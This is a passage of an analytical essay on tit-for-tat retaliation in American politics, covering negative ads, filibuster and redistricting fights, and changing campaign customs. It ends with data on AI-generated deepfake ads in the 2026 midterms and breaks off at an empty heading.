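The size of the response determines whether attacks can spiral. Suppose a new adviser makes candidate A 10 points more negative. B responds, A responds to B's response, and so on. If each candidate's negativity rises by 28 percent of the other's increase, A becomes about 11 points more negative in total and B about 3. At 90 percent, the totals are about 53 and 47 points. If each candidate fully matches the other's increase, both keep escalating until every ad is negative. Retaliation at the House rate of 28 percent therefore fades out, while retaliation at the Senate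 rate of 90 percent is close to a spiral.

### Why matching attacks need not be retaliation

Much of the Senate figure could come from close races, which give both candidates reason to attack. If all candidates made 70 percent of their ads negative in close races and 30 percent in safe ones, regardless of what their opponents did, both candidates would be 40 points more negative in close races than in safe ones. A comparison across races would then show opponents matching each other one for one, even though no one had retaliated.

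Rival campaigns can advertise in similar ways without copying each other. Banda's *Reexamining the Effects of Electoral Competition on Negative Advertising* (2021) covers 374 Senate and governor's campaigns between 2000 and 2018 and finds that competition itself makes campaigns more negative. The number of ads can also match closely. Ridout, Fowler and Franz's *Understanding the Message(s)* (2025) reports that in the 2024 presidential race, the correlation between the two sides' ad totals across local television markets was 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both campaigns were mostly trying to reach the same voters in the same swing states.

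Researchers can remove part of the problem by comparing a race with itself over time. *Who let the dogs out?* compares each congressional district with its own average and adjusts for the number of days left, so a district where races are always close no longer distorts the result. In *Competition and the Dynamics of Issue Convergence*, Banda argues for this approach more generally, because earlier studies of how candidates react to each other compared races at a single point in time, which can mislead. Banda tracked 51 issues through 93 Senate campaigns and found that candidates give an issue more attention when their opponents do. But the response amounts to "only a fraction" of the opponent's additional ads, according to Banda's summary for the London School of Economics. The study concerns topics rather than tone, but its result is consistent with the daily House data.

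Comparing a race with itself at different times does not control for events that affect both candidates during the race. If a poll shows the lead shrinking, the trailing candidate may attack on Monday and the leader on Tuesday, each because of the poll. Press attention can also prompt both candidates to attack. *Who let the dogs out?* estimates that when newspapers turn their attention to a race, the share of ads that are negative rises from 50 to 67 percent on days when candidates advertise.

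The paper's method shows what a convincing test of retaliation would need. Attacks attract reporters, so a correlation between coverage and attacks would not show which caused the other. The paper therefore relies on changes in coverage unrelated to the candidates' ads. For instance, a professional football game or a major crime takes up space in the local newspaper but gives neither candidate a reason to change tone. The paper also uses differences in how early newspaper chains start to cover politics.

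A test of retaliation would need a similar factor that pushes only one candidate to attack. The paper has no such factor for the rival's attacks, so its 3.5-point estimate may still partly reflect causes that affect both candidates. The estimate could also be too low, because campaigns in those years could rarely film a new ad overnight, and a next-day response usually meant switching to an attack ad they had already made. A new ad made in reply and aired two weeks later would not be counted as a response to the original attack.

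There is some evidence that campaigns answer attacks after a delay. Ma, Atkin and colleagues analysed weekly advertising from 2011 and 2012 and found that spending on attacks on Mitt Romney predicted spending on attacks on Barack Obama three to four weeks later. But this is a single contest, and both sides were planning around the same calendar of primaries, conventions and debates, which could easily explain the lag.

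Money is another shared cause of attacks. Lagziel, Raveh and Zhang (2025), in *Do campaign contributions fuel political sabotage?*, matched donations to television ads by candidate and date in governor's races, and concluded that more funding can lead candidates to escalate their attacks. If an attack prompts the target's supporters to donate, and the target spends the money on attack ads, the result will look like retaliation. It arguably is retaliation, though the donors, not the candidate, would be reacting to the attack.

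Campaigns generally become more negative as an election approaches, but most of this late increase is probably not retaliation. Among Republican ads in House races in 2024, Ridout and colleagues found that the positive share fell from about 80 percent in the first week of September to around 20 percent in the last week of the campaign. If retaliation were driving this, candidates should track each other more closely over time. But Banda (2024), in *Timing and responsiveness in American political advertising campaigns*, found that in 256 Senate and governor's contests, candidates' negative advertising depended less on their opponents' as Election Day approached. He suggests that campaigns use the early months to find a strategy that works and then stick to it.

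In the House data, candidates who had run against each other two years earlier were about as negative as other candidates, although game theory suggests that rivals who expect to meet again should be more restrained. The estimate is imprecise, and candidates who have met before do not necessarily expect to meet again.

Retaliation is also hard to identify in primaries, where rivals share a party. Peterson and Djupe's *When Primary Campaigns Go Negative*, which studies contested Senate primaries in 1998, traces negativity to the stage of the race, whether an incumbent is running, and the number and strength of challengers. A candidate in a crowded primary for an open seat may therefore attack and be attacked because of these conditions, even if no one is retaliating.

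### Does attacking pay?

Retaliation makes sense for a campaign only if attacks work, and the evidence that they do is weaker than most consultants assume. In 2007 Lau, Lee Sigelman and Ivy Brown Rovner statistically pooled the results of 111 studies in a meta-analysis. They found that people remember negative ads better and learn somewhat more about the campaign from them, but found no reliable evidence that going negative wins votes. Attacks lower opinions of both the target and the attacker. Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows* concludes that work since 2007 has mostly confirmed this, and that canvassing and making a candidate's name familiar appear to be more effective.

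Some studies of real ad campaigns have found different results. Bird and Peress studied presidential primaries from 2000 to 2016, using a method they developed to separate the effect of ads from the circumstances that lead candidates to buy them. Positive ads improved their sponsor's favorability and vote share, and negative ads improved them more. Ma and colleagues also found that spending on negative ads raised support for the sponsor in 2012. One possible reason for the difference is that experimenters often write the attacks themselves, while campaigns test theirs and broadcast the ones that seem to work. The safest conclusion is that the average attack does little, though a well-chosen one sometimes helps.

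In nearly 100 Senate elections, relevant criticism that voters saw as legitimate hurt its target, while irrelevant and strident criticism hurt both candidates.

The most important finding for tit-for-tat may be that voters judge candidates relative to each other. Banda and Windett's *Negative Advertising and the Dynamics of Candidate Support*, a study of 80 statewide races, found that support falls for a candidate who is more negative than the opponent. If so, the first attacker loses support, but a target who only catches up does not. This discourages attacking first but does little to discourage retaliation, and once both sides are equally negative, neither loses much support by staying that way. On the other hand, a candidate who unilaterally stopped attacking would make the opponent the more negative one, which gives at least some reason to stop.

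Candidates attack less in crowded races, where some of the benefit can go to a rival who stayed out of the fight. In US primaries for offices below the presidency in 2002, 2004 and 2008, candidates in two-way races were more than twice as likely to go negative as candidates in larger fields. Galasso and colleagues found in a field experiment during an Italian mayoral election that attacks helped the third candidate. They also ran a survey experiment with fictitious candidates, so party loyalty and tactical voting could not affect the results. The attack did not harm the target, but the attacker lost a good deal of support, and the candidate who had stayed out of it benefited most. Respondents also thought the attacker less cooperative and more extreme.

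Campaigns may retaliate anyway, because their advisers tell them to. Peterson and Djupe quote one version of this advice from a 1997 book by Victor Kamber, a political consultant who criticized negative campaigning: "If attacked hit back even harder". Attacks also bring campaigns free publicity. The political scientist John Geer points out that no reporter will cover an ad in which John McCain says he wants better-educated children. But McCain's 2008 ad accusing Obama of backing "comprehensive sex education" for kindergartners attracted plenty of coverage.

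Candidates can also leave the attacks, and much of the backlash, to others. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), which tracks political ads on television, found that in federal races in the autumn of 2024, pure attacks made up about 29 percent of the ads that candidates ran on their own, 71 percent of those from outside groups and 97 percent of those from parties alone. A study of only candidates' own ads would therefore miss much of the retaliation.

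### A spiral, a plateau or a cycle?

If attacks reliably provoked equal attacks, American campaigns should have become steadily more negative until they had no positive ads left. For a while, they seemed to be doing so. Geer's counts show that presidential advertising grew much more negative between 1960 and 2004, and the rise then became steeper, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Pro-Obama Advertisers Had Over 2 to 1 Advantage in Last Two Weeks*. Between the summers of 2008 and 2012, pure attacks rose from 24 to 46 percent of ads supporting Obama, and from 41 to 72 percent of those supporting his Republican opponents.

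Since then the congressional figures have been fairly flat. Ridout and colleagues report that about 80 percent of Senate ads in the autumn of 2024 were attack or contrast ads, the highest share since their series began in 2012, but only by a few points. The House share has been above 60 percent in every autumn campaign since 2012 and was slightly lower in 2024 than in 2022. Governor's races show a similar pattern over a shorter period. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Candidates More Negative than Democrats* reports that pure attacks made up 38 percent of early-autumn ads in 2010, 45 percent in 2014 and 43 percent in 2018.

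The share of negative ads seems to have leveled off, and these figures show no sign of a cycle in which campaigns tire of attacks and return to positive ads. But the share cannot exceed 100 percent, and some campaigns have nearly reached that limit. Fewer than one in 200 ads supporting Donald Trump in the 2024 general election were positive. Once most ads are negative, campaigns can escalate only by making the attacks harsher or less honest, which counting ads by tone would not detect.

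We also can't rely on voters' impressions. YouGov's *Negativity* (2010) cites a Pew survey from that October in which 67 percent of the public thought the campaign was more negative than in previous years and 13 percent thought it was less negative. People may well say campaigns are more negative than before in most years, whatever the trend.

The plateau could be a low-norm equilibrium, but the daily pattern in House races fits that explanation poorly. Many candidates begin with positive ads and turn negative later, even though they surely expect to be attacked. Candidates would produce the same figures without any norm if they introduced themselves first and then criticized their opponents.

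### Do attack ads harm elections?

Ansolabehere and Iyengar argued in the 1990s that negative campaigning does damage by keeping people from voting. In their experiments, people who saw a negative ad instead of a positive one were about 5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote. They found a similar pattern in the 1992 Senate elections. Among people who voted for president, 6 percent skipped the Senate race on the same ballot where the campaign was negative, compared with 3.3 percent where it was positive. They suggested that attacks discourage the target's supporters, who find it easier to stay home than to switch sides, and may also turn voters against both candidates.

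The Senate comparison is suggestive, but negative races also differ from positive ones in other ways. Closeness probably doesn't explain the result, because close races usually attract voters. Unpopular candidates are a more plausible explanation, because they invite attacks and also give people a reason to leave the Senate line on the ballot blank.

Later research has not supported a general effect on turnout. Lau, Sigelman and Rovner found no reliable evidence that negative campaigns depress it, though they slightly lowered trust in government and people's sense that they can influence politics. *Negative Campaigning* (2005), a review of Lau and Pomper's book on Senate elections from 1992 to 2002, recommends the book to anyone who thinks that attacks depress turnout or harm democracy. The damage may be limited to certain kinds of attack. Mudslinging tends to lower turnout, as do attacks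 that reach people after they have chosen a candidate, when the only possible effect is to discourage them from voting for that candidate.

Geer's *In Defense of Negativity* (2006) goes further and argues that attack ads are good for voters. A candidate can promise better schools without giving specifics, but an accusation needs evidence to be believed. Geer found that attacks in presidential ads were more specific about issues than positive ads and cited a source more often. YouGov's article adds that opposition depends on criticism, and gives the example of the Tea Party, a conservative movement that began in 2009 and reshaped American politics by attacking those in power.

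The 2024 campaign offers some support for Geer. Ridout and colleagues classified more than 90 percent of advertising for Trump as focused on policy, the highest share for any presidential candidate since 2008, although almost none of it was positive. But ads about policy can still mislead, as McCain's ad about kindergartners did.

Ansolabehere and Iyengar are partly answering a different question from Geer. Voters can learn from an attack and still like politics less afterwards, which is roughly what the meta-analysis found. Geer has the stronger case when attacks are accurate, but his argument gives no reason to value inaccurate ones.

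### What carries over to deepfakes

An attack ad may be true, but a deepfake shows a scene that never took place, so Geer's defence applies at most to the claim the deepfake makes. Stacy Garrity's ad, for example, makes a claim about donations and data centers that voters could check, and she could have made it without an artificial Josh Shapiro. The scene adds emotion and attracts attention, but it provides no evidence for the claim.

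In *Going Dirty*, Mark reserves the term "negative campaigning" for charges that contain "at least a kernel of truth". He separates it from dirty tricks, such as a letter planted in a New Hampshire newspaper before the 1972 primary, which alleged that Senator Edmund Muskie had approved a slur. A deepfake with invented words and no label is much closer to the letter than to an attack ad. A labelled deepfake of a real quotation falls somewhere between the two.

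Research on attack ads is of limited use for understanding norms. Rivals have long expected each other to attack, so an attack ad rarely breaks a rule, and the studies mostly measure how campaigns respond to ordinary competition. Campaigns might respond more strongly to a fabrication, because the target has a real grievance and a better excuse to retaliate. But they might also be less likely to respond in kind, because the target can make the fake itself the issue, whereas a candidate facing a true and damaging accusation has little to gain from discussing it and may prefer to change the subject with a counterattack.

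The findings about who attacks, and when, should carry over better to AI. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported in June that campaigns were using AI almost exclusively to attack opponents. Close races, press attention and new money will therefore tend to produce deepfakes on both sides for the same reasons they produce attack ads on both sides. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI. In any such collection, we would expect pairs of ads from opposing sides of the same race even if nobody retaliated.

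Video generators could make retaliation more common than it was in the House races of the early 2000s, when a campaign that wanted to respond the next day had to use an ad it had already made. Within hours, a campaign can now make a new ad that mimics the attack it is answering.

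## Historical cases: what happened after one side broke a political norm

Breaches of norms in Congress and the state legislatures are clearer than those in attack ads, because each move has a date and usually a speech defending it. Campaigns have also had some clear breaches, going back to when Americans expected presidential candidates to stay at home.

### Constitutional hardball

Tushnet (2004) introduced the term "constitutional hardball" for legal moves that break settled expectations. Politicians who play hardball think the stakes are so high that losing would set them back badly, perhaps permanently. This belief makes them hard to deter, because a party that expects one victory to settle matters for a generation has little reason to fear retaliation in the next round.

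*How Democracies Die* (Levitsky and Ziblatt, 2018) argues that two unwritten norms protected American democracy for most of the twentieth century. They were mutual toleration, where parties accept each other as legitimate rivals, and forbearance, where politicians don't use their legal powers to the full. By the book's account, both norms began to weaken in the 1980s and 1990s, and the root cause was extreme polarization.

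Polarization would push both parties towards hardball even if neither were responding to the other. But retaliation can add to the damage. Lawfare's review of the book warns that even a successful defence against norm-breaking can weaken institutions if the defenders break important norms themselves.

Constitutional hardball is a useful comparison for AI-generated attack ads because both are usually legal and only political penalties discourage them. But as Fishkin and Pozen (2018) note in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*, rhetorical attacks rarely disrupt the workings of government, so the ads are not hardball themselves. Restraint should also be easier to sustain in a legislature than in a campaign, because legislators face the same opponents for years.

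### Do both parties play it equally?

Tushnet expected that when one side starts to play hardball, the other will join in. Fishkin and Pozen agree that hardball is reciprocal, but argue that since the mid-1990s Republican officials have played it more often and more aggressively than Democrats. Their examples include the government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996 and repeated threats to default on the national debt.

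Bernstein (2018), in *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much*, replied that the answer depends on what one counts. If Congress is to blame for a shutdown whenever it rejects the president's terms, then Democrats in Congress caused nine shutdowns under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush. Bernstein also asked how anyone could compare the seriousness of two breaches. In 2003 Democrats denied Miguel Estrada a vote on his appeals court nomination, and in 2016 Republicans denied Merrick Garland a vote on his Supreme Court nomination. The Supreme Court seat was more important, but the earlier refusal may have weakened the norm that would have protected Garland.

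Fishkin and Pozen's reply, *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball*, argues that both sides can play constitutional hardball without playing it equally hard. It suggests asking which side wanted to change the existing arrangement. During the shutdown that began in December 2018, House Democrats repeatedly passed bills to reopen the government without new conditions, while President Trump insisted on $5.7 billion for a border wall. In *Hardball vs. Beanball*, Jed Shugerman argues that Fishkin and Pozen's original article understated the imbalance. He proposes the term "beanball" for especially antidemocratic tactics meant to remove an opponent from political competition.

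Bernstein is right that there is no neutral way to count hardball, and Fishkin and Pozen largely concede this. But their test works reasonably well when the earlier arrangement is clear, and it supports their view of the 2018–19 shutdown.

Fishkin's *Narrative Hardball* (2020) describes Democrats as responding "over and over", but with much less aggressive forms of hardball. If each response is milder than the provocation, retaliation should die out, as it would at the rate of retaliation found in House advertising. If hardball has still increased, something other than retaliation, such as polarization, has probably kept restarting it.

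### The filibuster for nominations, 2003–2017

Senators can block a nominee by prolonging debate, a tactic called a filibuster. The Senate can end the debate by voting for cloture. In 2003 cloture took 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators could stop a nominee whom the majority supported.

For decades, senators seldom tried to filibuster nominations. The Congressional Research Service's *Cloture Attempts on Nominations* found that senators sought cloture on no nominations before 1968 and on no more than three in any two-year Congress between 1979 and 1992. Cloture motions are an imperfect measure of filibusters, because leaders sometimes file them just to save time and sometimes keep disputed nominees off the floor. But Democrats had the opportunity to filibuster in Reagan's first six years, when they were a Senate minority facing a Republican president, the same position from which they later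 filibustered heavily. The low numbers therefore seem to reflect restraint, at least in part.

In 2003 Democrats began to filibuster George W. Bush's nominees to the federal appeals courts systematically. They considered the nominees too conservative and resented that a Republican Senate had left dozens of Bill Clinton's judicial nominees without a vote. In 2003 and 2004, almost 80 percent of the nominations on which senators sought cloture failed. Republicans date the breach earlier. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2017), Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa traced it to a Democratic retreat in 2001, where legal advisers had urged senators to "change the ground rules".

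Republican leaders threatened to abolish these filibusters by a simple majority vote, a step so disruptive that senators called it the "nuclear option". In May 2005, seven senators from each party made a deal to prevent this. The seven Democrats agreed to filibuster judicial nominees only in "extraordinary circumstances", and the seven Republicans agreed to oppose changing the rule.

After Barack Obama took office in 2009, Republicans retaliated in kind by filibustering judicial nominees, a tactic they had condemned. Grassley explained that his side disliked filibusters of judges but did not think there should be "two sets of rules", one for each party's presidents. In 2011 and 2012 senators sought cloture on a record 33 nominations, though the Senate confirmed 23 of those nominees without a cloture vote.

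In January 2013 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, chose to keep the filibuster in what Talking Points Memo's *Requiem For The Filibuster* calls a "handshake deal" with his Republican counterpart, Mitch McConnell. Later that year Republicans blocked three nominees to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 21 November Democrats used the nuclear option, which let a simple majority end debate on any nomination except one to the Supreme Court.

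Reid complained in the Congressional Record (2013) of time wasted on "partisan obstruction". In prepared remarks published by the news site ENEWSPF (2013), he promised that the change would "apply equally to both parties". The Senate Republican Policy Committee accused him of breaking his word in *Dems’ Filibuster Fraud*. According to Ballotpedia's *"Nuclear option" invoked by U.S. Senate* (2013), McConnell warned that "the shoe is sometimes on the other foot".

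The exception for the Supreme Court lasted less than three and a half years. In 2016 Republicans refused to consider Garland, citing a 1992 speech in which Joe Biden, then a Democratic senator, opposed filling a vacancy in an election year. When Trump nominated Neil Gorsuch to the same seat, Democrats filibustered. One Democratic senator said in the Congressional Record that the refusal to vote on Garland was "the most obvious reason for our problems this week".

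On 6 April 2017 McConnell argued that Reid's precedent already covered Supreme Court nominees. The presiding officer ruled against him, but the Senate overturned the ruling 52 to 48, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Proceedings Establishing Majority Cloture for Supreme Court Nominations* (2017). The Senate confirmed Gorsuch the next day.

Either party can appear to be the aggressor, depending on where the account begins. Tushnet observed that each side in such disputes says the other broke the understanding first, and that the earlier breach had already destroyed it. Senators could therefore break the rule while claiming it no longer existed.

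The pattern is close to tit-for-tat, but with escalation. Republicans copied the Democratic filibusters, Democrats responded by abolishing most of them, and Republicans then abolished more. Which party held the Senate and the presidency also mattered. According to the Congressional Research Service, cloture attempts were most common when the president's opponents were in the Senate minority. They fell in 2007 and 2008, when Democrats held the majority and could stop Bush's nominees without a filibuster.

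Democrats did not restore the 60-vote threshold for nominations when they regained the Senate in 2021. A party that restored it would have limited its own power, and the next majority could have abolished it again. So neither party could gain by restoring it alone, as one would expect in a low-norm equilibrium.

Whether this was a loss is debatable. Presidents can now appoint judges without any support from the other party, which gives them less reason to choose moderates. But before 2003 a simple majority was usually enough in practice to confirm a judge, so the change mainly removed a power that minorities had rarely used.

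### Mid-decade redistricting, 2003–2026

States redraw their congressional districts after each ten-year census. In the late nineteenth century, some legislatures also redrew them between censuses whenever party control changed. By the end of the twentieth century, no federal law forbade this, but the parties had an "unspoken compact" against it, according to a reference book quoted by Fishkin and Pozen.

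Republicans broke the norm against redrawing congressional maps mid-decade in Colorado and Texas in 2003 and in Georgia two years later. They had an excuse in Colorado and Texas, where courts had drawn the existing maps after the legislatures deadlocked. The Colorado Supreme Court struck down that state's new map, but Texas Republicans went from 15 of their state's 32 House seats to 21 at the next election. Democrats controlled Illinois's government and could have retaliated there but did not. For the next two decades, states mostly redrew their maps only after a census or a court ruling.

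Pozen (2019), in *Hardball and/as Anti-Hardball*, proposed a remedy he called "anti-hardball", which would move the power to draw districts from legislators to a neutral body. California voters had already done this for congressional districts in 2010. But a state with a neutral commission can't easily retaliate against a state that doesn't have one.

In the summer of 2025 Trump urged Republican states to redraw their maps before the midterms and said his party was "entitled to five more seats" in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott put redistricting on the agenda of a special session in July. He cited a letter from the Justice Department that alleged racial bias in several existing districts, though Republican legislators openly said they aimed to win more seats. Democratic legislators left the state for two weeks to prevent a vote. Abbott signed the new map on 29 August.

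California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had warned that his state would respond. An early version of the California plan would have taken effect only if another state redrew its map first, which made it an explicit threat to retaliate in kind. The threat did not deter Texas Republicans. The California legislature put Proposition 50 on the ballot on 21 August, and about 64 percent of voters approved it on 4 November. It replaced the commission's map through 2030 with one meant to give Democrats five more seats.

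By then, Republicans had also passed new maps in Missouri, in September, and North Carolina, in October. Phil Berger, the leader of the North Carolina Senate, said his state's map would keep Newsom from deciding which party controlled the House. Berger was citing California's retaliation as a reason for a further breach, although Californians had not yet voted on it. His party would have wanted the extra seat even without Newsom's plan, so his explanation may have been partly a pretext.

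*Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026), published after the election, lists nine states with new maps: Alabama, California, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina, Ohio, Tennessee, Texas and Utah. Ohio's and Utah's maps were not part of the retaliation, since Ohio's constitution required a new map and Utah's followed a court ruling. California is the only state on the list where Democrats redrew the map by choice.

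A Supreme Court decision in April 2026 greatly weakened the Voting Rights Act and ensured that the national map would favour Republicans, according to *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026). The decision fits the model of Helmke and colleagues, in which a party with more legal room to act has less reason to fear retaliation.

Republicans gained much less from redrawing districts than they had hoped. They had redrawn the Texas map to win five more seats, but on election night *Texas GOP's gerrymander could backfire in U.S. House races* (Hammann and Birenbaum, 2026) reported that the party might end up with a net loss there. Republicans lost all nine of the redrawn districts that forecasters had rated as toss-ups or as favouring Democrats. Representative Shomari Figures of Alabama, whose district Republicans had redrawn against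 him, won nearly 54 percent of the vote (News From The States, *Trump’s gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats*, 2026). Nationally, Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 House seats.

A Democratic redistricting group said that Republicans had made no net gains in the states where they had targeted Democratic seats. But Rakich's analysis suggests that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps, helped by the new lines in Texas and Florida. Both can be true, because the new maps could have saved seats that Republicans would otherwise have lost. The redrawn maps seem to have helped Republicans, but not enough to keep their majority.

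It is too early to say whether the compact will return. California's commission is due to draw the maps again after the 2030 census, so the retaliation there is due to end then. A good test will be whether states redraw their maps before 2028 without a new provocation. The harm to voters is easier to see here than with the filibuster. Kosuke Imai, a Harvard political scientist, told Cameron that gerrymandering reduces electoral competition, and retaliation in another state does not restore it.

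This norm survived one breach but collapsed after another. Democrats didn't retaliate after the first, and most states kept to the old practice for twenty years. Democrats retaliated within weeks of the second, and more states followed. This doesn't prove that retaliation caused the spread, because in 2025 the president was also pressing Republican states to act.

### When candidates changed how they campaigned

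For much of the nineteenth century, Americans thought it undignified for a presidential candidate to ask for votes in person. William Henry Harrison broke the custom in 1840 by giving campaign speeches, and won. His opponent, President Martin Van Buren, did not tour in response. Stephen Douglas toured in 1860 and lost to Abraham Lincoln, who stayed home in Illinois.

In 1896 William Jennings Bryan campaigned by train, travelling about 18,000 miles. William McKinley stayed home and received visitors on his front porch, reportedly saying that he might as well put up a trapeze on his lawn and compete with a professional athlete as go out speaking against Bryan. McKinley won, but by 1908 both major candidates were touring, and eventually sitting presidents did too.

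The custom took most of a century to disappear, and opponents who stayed at home often won. Railways and larger audiences explain the change better than retaliation does. Few people would now call the change a loss, since voters got to hear the candidates directly.

Public financing collapsed much faster. From 1976, a major-party presidential nominee could take a federal grant for the general election if they accepted a spending limit and gave up private donations. Every nominee did so through 2004. But the limits were already failing in the primaries, which had a separate system that George W. Bush opted out of in 2000. When Howard Dean opted out in November 2003, John Kerry, his rival for the Democratic nomination, followed within a week.

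In June 2008 Barack Obama became the first major-party nominee to refuse the public grant for the general election. He had earlier said he would seek an agreement with the Republican nominee to stay in the public financing system, but now he called it broken and said his opponents had learned to exploit it. John McCain accepted the grant of about $84 million and kept to its spending limit, while Obama raised about $750 million over the whole campaign. Both nominees refused the grant in 2012, and no major-party nominee has taken it since.

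McCain never copied Obama, yet the norm disappeared by the next election. The result resembles a low-norm equilibrium, because a candidate who accepted the spending limit alone would be heavily outspent. But a candidate with Obama's donors would have opted out even if sure that the opponent would not, which is what happens when candidates all adopt a useful tactic. The change was probably a loss for anyone who wanted candidates to depend less on donors, but a candidate who accepted the limit today would have trouble answering super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums.

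Lyndon Johnson's 1964 "Daisy" ad is a closer parallel to deepfakes. It showed a girl counting the petals of a daisy, followed by a countdown and a nuclear explosion. The ad never named his opponent, Barry Goldwater, but viewers understood that it portrayed him as reckless. Republicans protested. The campaign aired the ad only once, on 7 September, but news programmes replayed it.

Goldwater could have answered Johnson's 1964 "Daisy" ad with something similarly inflammatory. His supporters made *Choice*, a half-hour film that used riots and nudity to suggest moral decay under Johnson, but Goldwater called it racist and stopped the broadcast. Despite his restraint in this case, presidential advertising became more negative over the following decades. It is unclear how much harm the "Daisy" ad did, because it raised a real question about nuclear weapons but greatly exaggerated the danger.

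In 1988 a group supporting George H. W. Bush ran an ad about Willie Horton, a Black man serving a life sentence for murder in Massachusetts. Horton had fled during a weekend furlough from prison and later raped a woman. Michael Dukakis, the Democratic nominee, was governor at the time. The Bush campaign said it had no part in the ad, but soon ran its own ad about furloughs, which did not mention Horton. The case was an early example of how an outside group can take the blame for an attack that helps a candidate.

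Dukakis was slow to respond, but in October his campaign ran a similar ad about Angel Medrano, a heroin dealer who had murdered a woman after the federal prison system furloughed him. If the Horton ad exploited racial fear, as many critics argued, the exchange did damage. But it also led newspapers to expand the "ad watches" that checked claims in campaign ads, and later ads of this kind still carried a penalty. In 2018, NBC, Fox News and Facebook stopped running a Trump campaign ad about an immigrant who had killed two sheriff's deputies.

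Kerry and Dukakis both copied a rival's breach within the same race. More often, the target did not copy the breach but later candidates did. A study limited to retaliation within a race would therefore miss much of how campaign standards have changed.

### Norms that survived or came back

Some attempts to break a norm failed because members of the offender's own party opposed them. In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt tried to add justices to the Supreme Court, which Congress could legally have allowed. Despite its huge Democratic majority, the Senate sent the bill back to committee, where it died. In January 2022 two Democrats joined Republicans to defeat an exception to the filibuster for voting-rights legislation.

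Some legislators in both parties similarly refused to redraw maps in the redistricting fight. In December 2025 the Indiana Senate rejected a new map by 31 votes to 19. Twenty-one Republicans voted against it, although Trump had threatened to support primary challengers against them. In Maryland the Democratic president of the state Senate, Bill Ferguson, refused to take up a retaliatory map, warning that it could fail in court and lose the party seats.

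Other norms returned after a breach. Roosevelt's third and fourth terms led to the Twenty-Second Amendment, which turned the old two-term custom into law. Chafetz and Pozen cite this as a case of *displacement*, and say officials often write a norm into law because they fear it is breaking down. Televised presidential debates were still a young norm, held only in the 1960 election, when they lapsed because leading candidates saw no advantage in them. They resumed in 1976 because President Gerald Ford was behind and wanted one. Candidates have also tried to restore restraint by agreement, as in Massachusetts in 2012 with the People's Pledge against outside advertising.

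In the cases where a norm held from the start, the decisive penalty usually came from the offender's own side rather than from a rival's retaliation. A party's members can stop a breach by withholding their votes, while a rival can often only complain or copy it. Campaigns have no equivalent vote, so a candidate's allies can criticize a deepfake but can't stop the campaign from posting it.

These cases show that a norm can break down for good and how that happens, but not how often a breach leads to lasting breakdown, because people remember breakdowns and forget breaches that had no lasting effect. Suppose 10 of every 100 breaches led to lasting breakdown, and historians recorded 9 of those 10 but only 6 of the other 90. Then 9 of the 15 recorded breaches, or 60 percent, would have led to breakdown, although the true rate was 10 percent. Even fewer records exist of tactics that nobody used,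 such as an ad that a candidate rejected in private. Goldwater's decision is known mainly because his supporters had already made the film.

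## The record of AI in campaigns from 2023 to 2026

Spending on AI-generated political ads in the United States rose from less than $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle to about $187 million in the 2026 cycle. Republican campaigns and groups paid for most of these ads. Democratic targets usually complained or ran ads denouncing the fakes, and there is little sign that they made deepfakes in reply. Republican primaries offer better examples of both sides using fakes against each other, but even there the dates and targets often suggest causes other than retaliation.

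### Paid ads

The Wesleyan Media Project published running totals during 2026, and the last row gives the figure that circulated after the election.

| Period | Ads found | Spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 cycle | – | under $50,000 | – | – | – |
| 2026 cycle, to late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| To early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
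| To 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |
| Whole 2026 cycle | – | $187 million | 90% | – | – |

The May figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and the October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Deck (2026) took the final figures from Poynter, a journalism institute, for *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

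The researchers find the ads by searching for AI labels and following news reports and AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising. Their own coders also flag ads that look synthetic. The researchers then add up AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors spent on each ad. They count the full amount whether an ad fakes an opponent throughout or uses AI only to replace stock footage of a handshake, an example from *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The $187 million therefore includes spending on ads that are not deepfakes.

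It also doesn't show how much the ads cost to make, since most of the money goes on getting an ad in front of viewers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes*, a review of AI in elections around the world in 2024, similarly argues that generative AI makes misinformation cheaper to create but not to distribute.

The count is also too low. No federal rule requires campaigns to label AI use, and Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said his team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. His example of an obvious deepfake was an ad from the Maine governor's race in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. Because such ads are the easiest to spot, the list probably overstates the share of campaigns' AI use that consists of attacks.

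Part of the fall in the share of labelled ads probably comes from how the researchers found the ads, rather than from campaigns dropping the courtesy of labelling them. In May the researchers relied mainly on labels and news reports, so they were bound to find labelled ads first. Their coders had only just started work, and as they caught up they added unlabelled ads. Bigger ad buys were also less likely to carry a label. In September the Wesleyan Media Project found that the 69 percent of ads without a label accounted for 78 percent of the spending.

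AI ads remain a small part of political advertising. Sponsors had spent more than $7 billion on all political ads by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so identified AI ads make up less than 3 percent of that total. Some of the jump after September is due to the autumn rise in political spending of every kind.

The party shares allow a rough test of retaliation. If Democrats had been answering Republican fakes with their own, their share of the ads should have grown as the attacks piled up. Instead it fell from 18 percent in May to 12 percent in October, and it ended at no more than 10 percent, since Republicans accounted for 90 percent of the final total. Democratic ads rose from about 6 to about 26 over those months, while Republican ads rose from about 23 to about 178. A few of the added Democratic ads may have been retaliation,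 but there were too few to suggest that the party was matching the Republicans.

### Routine content

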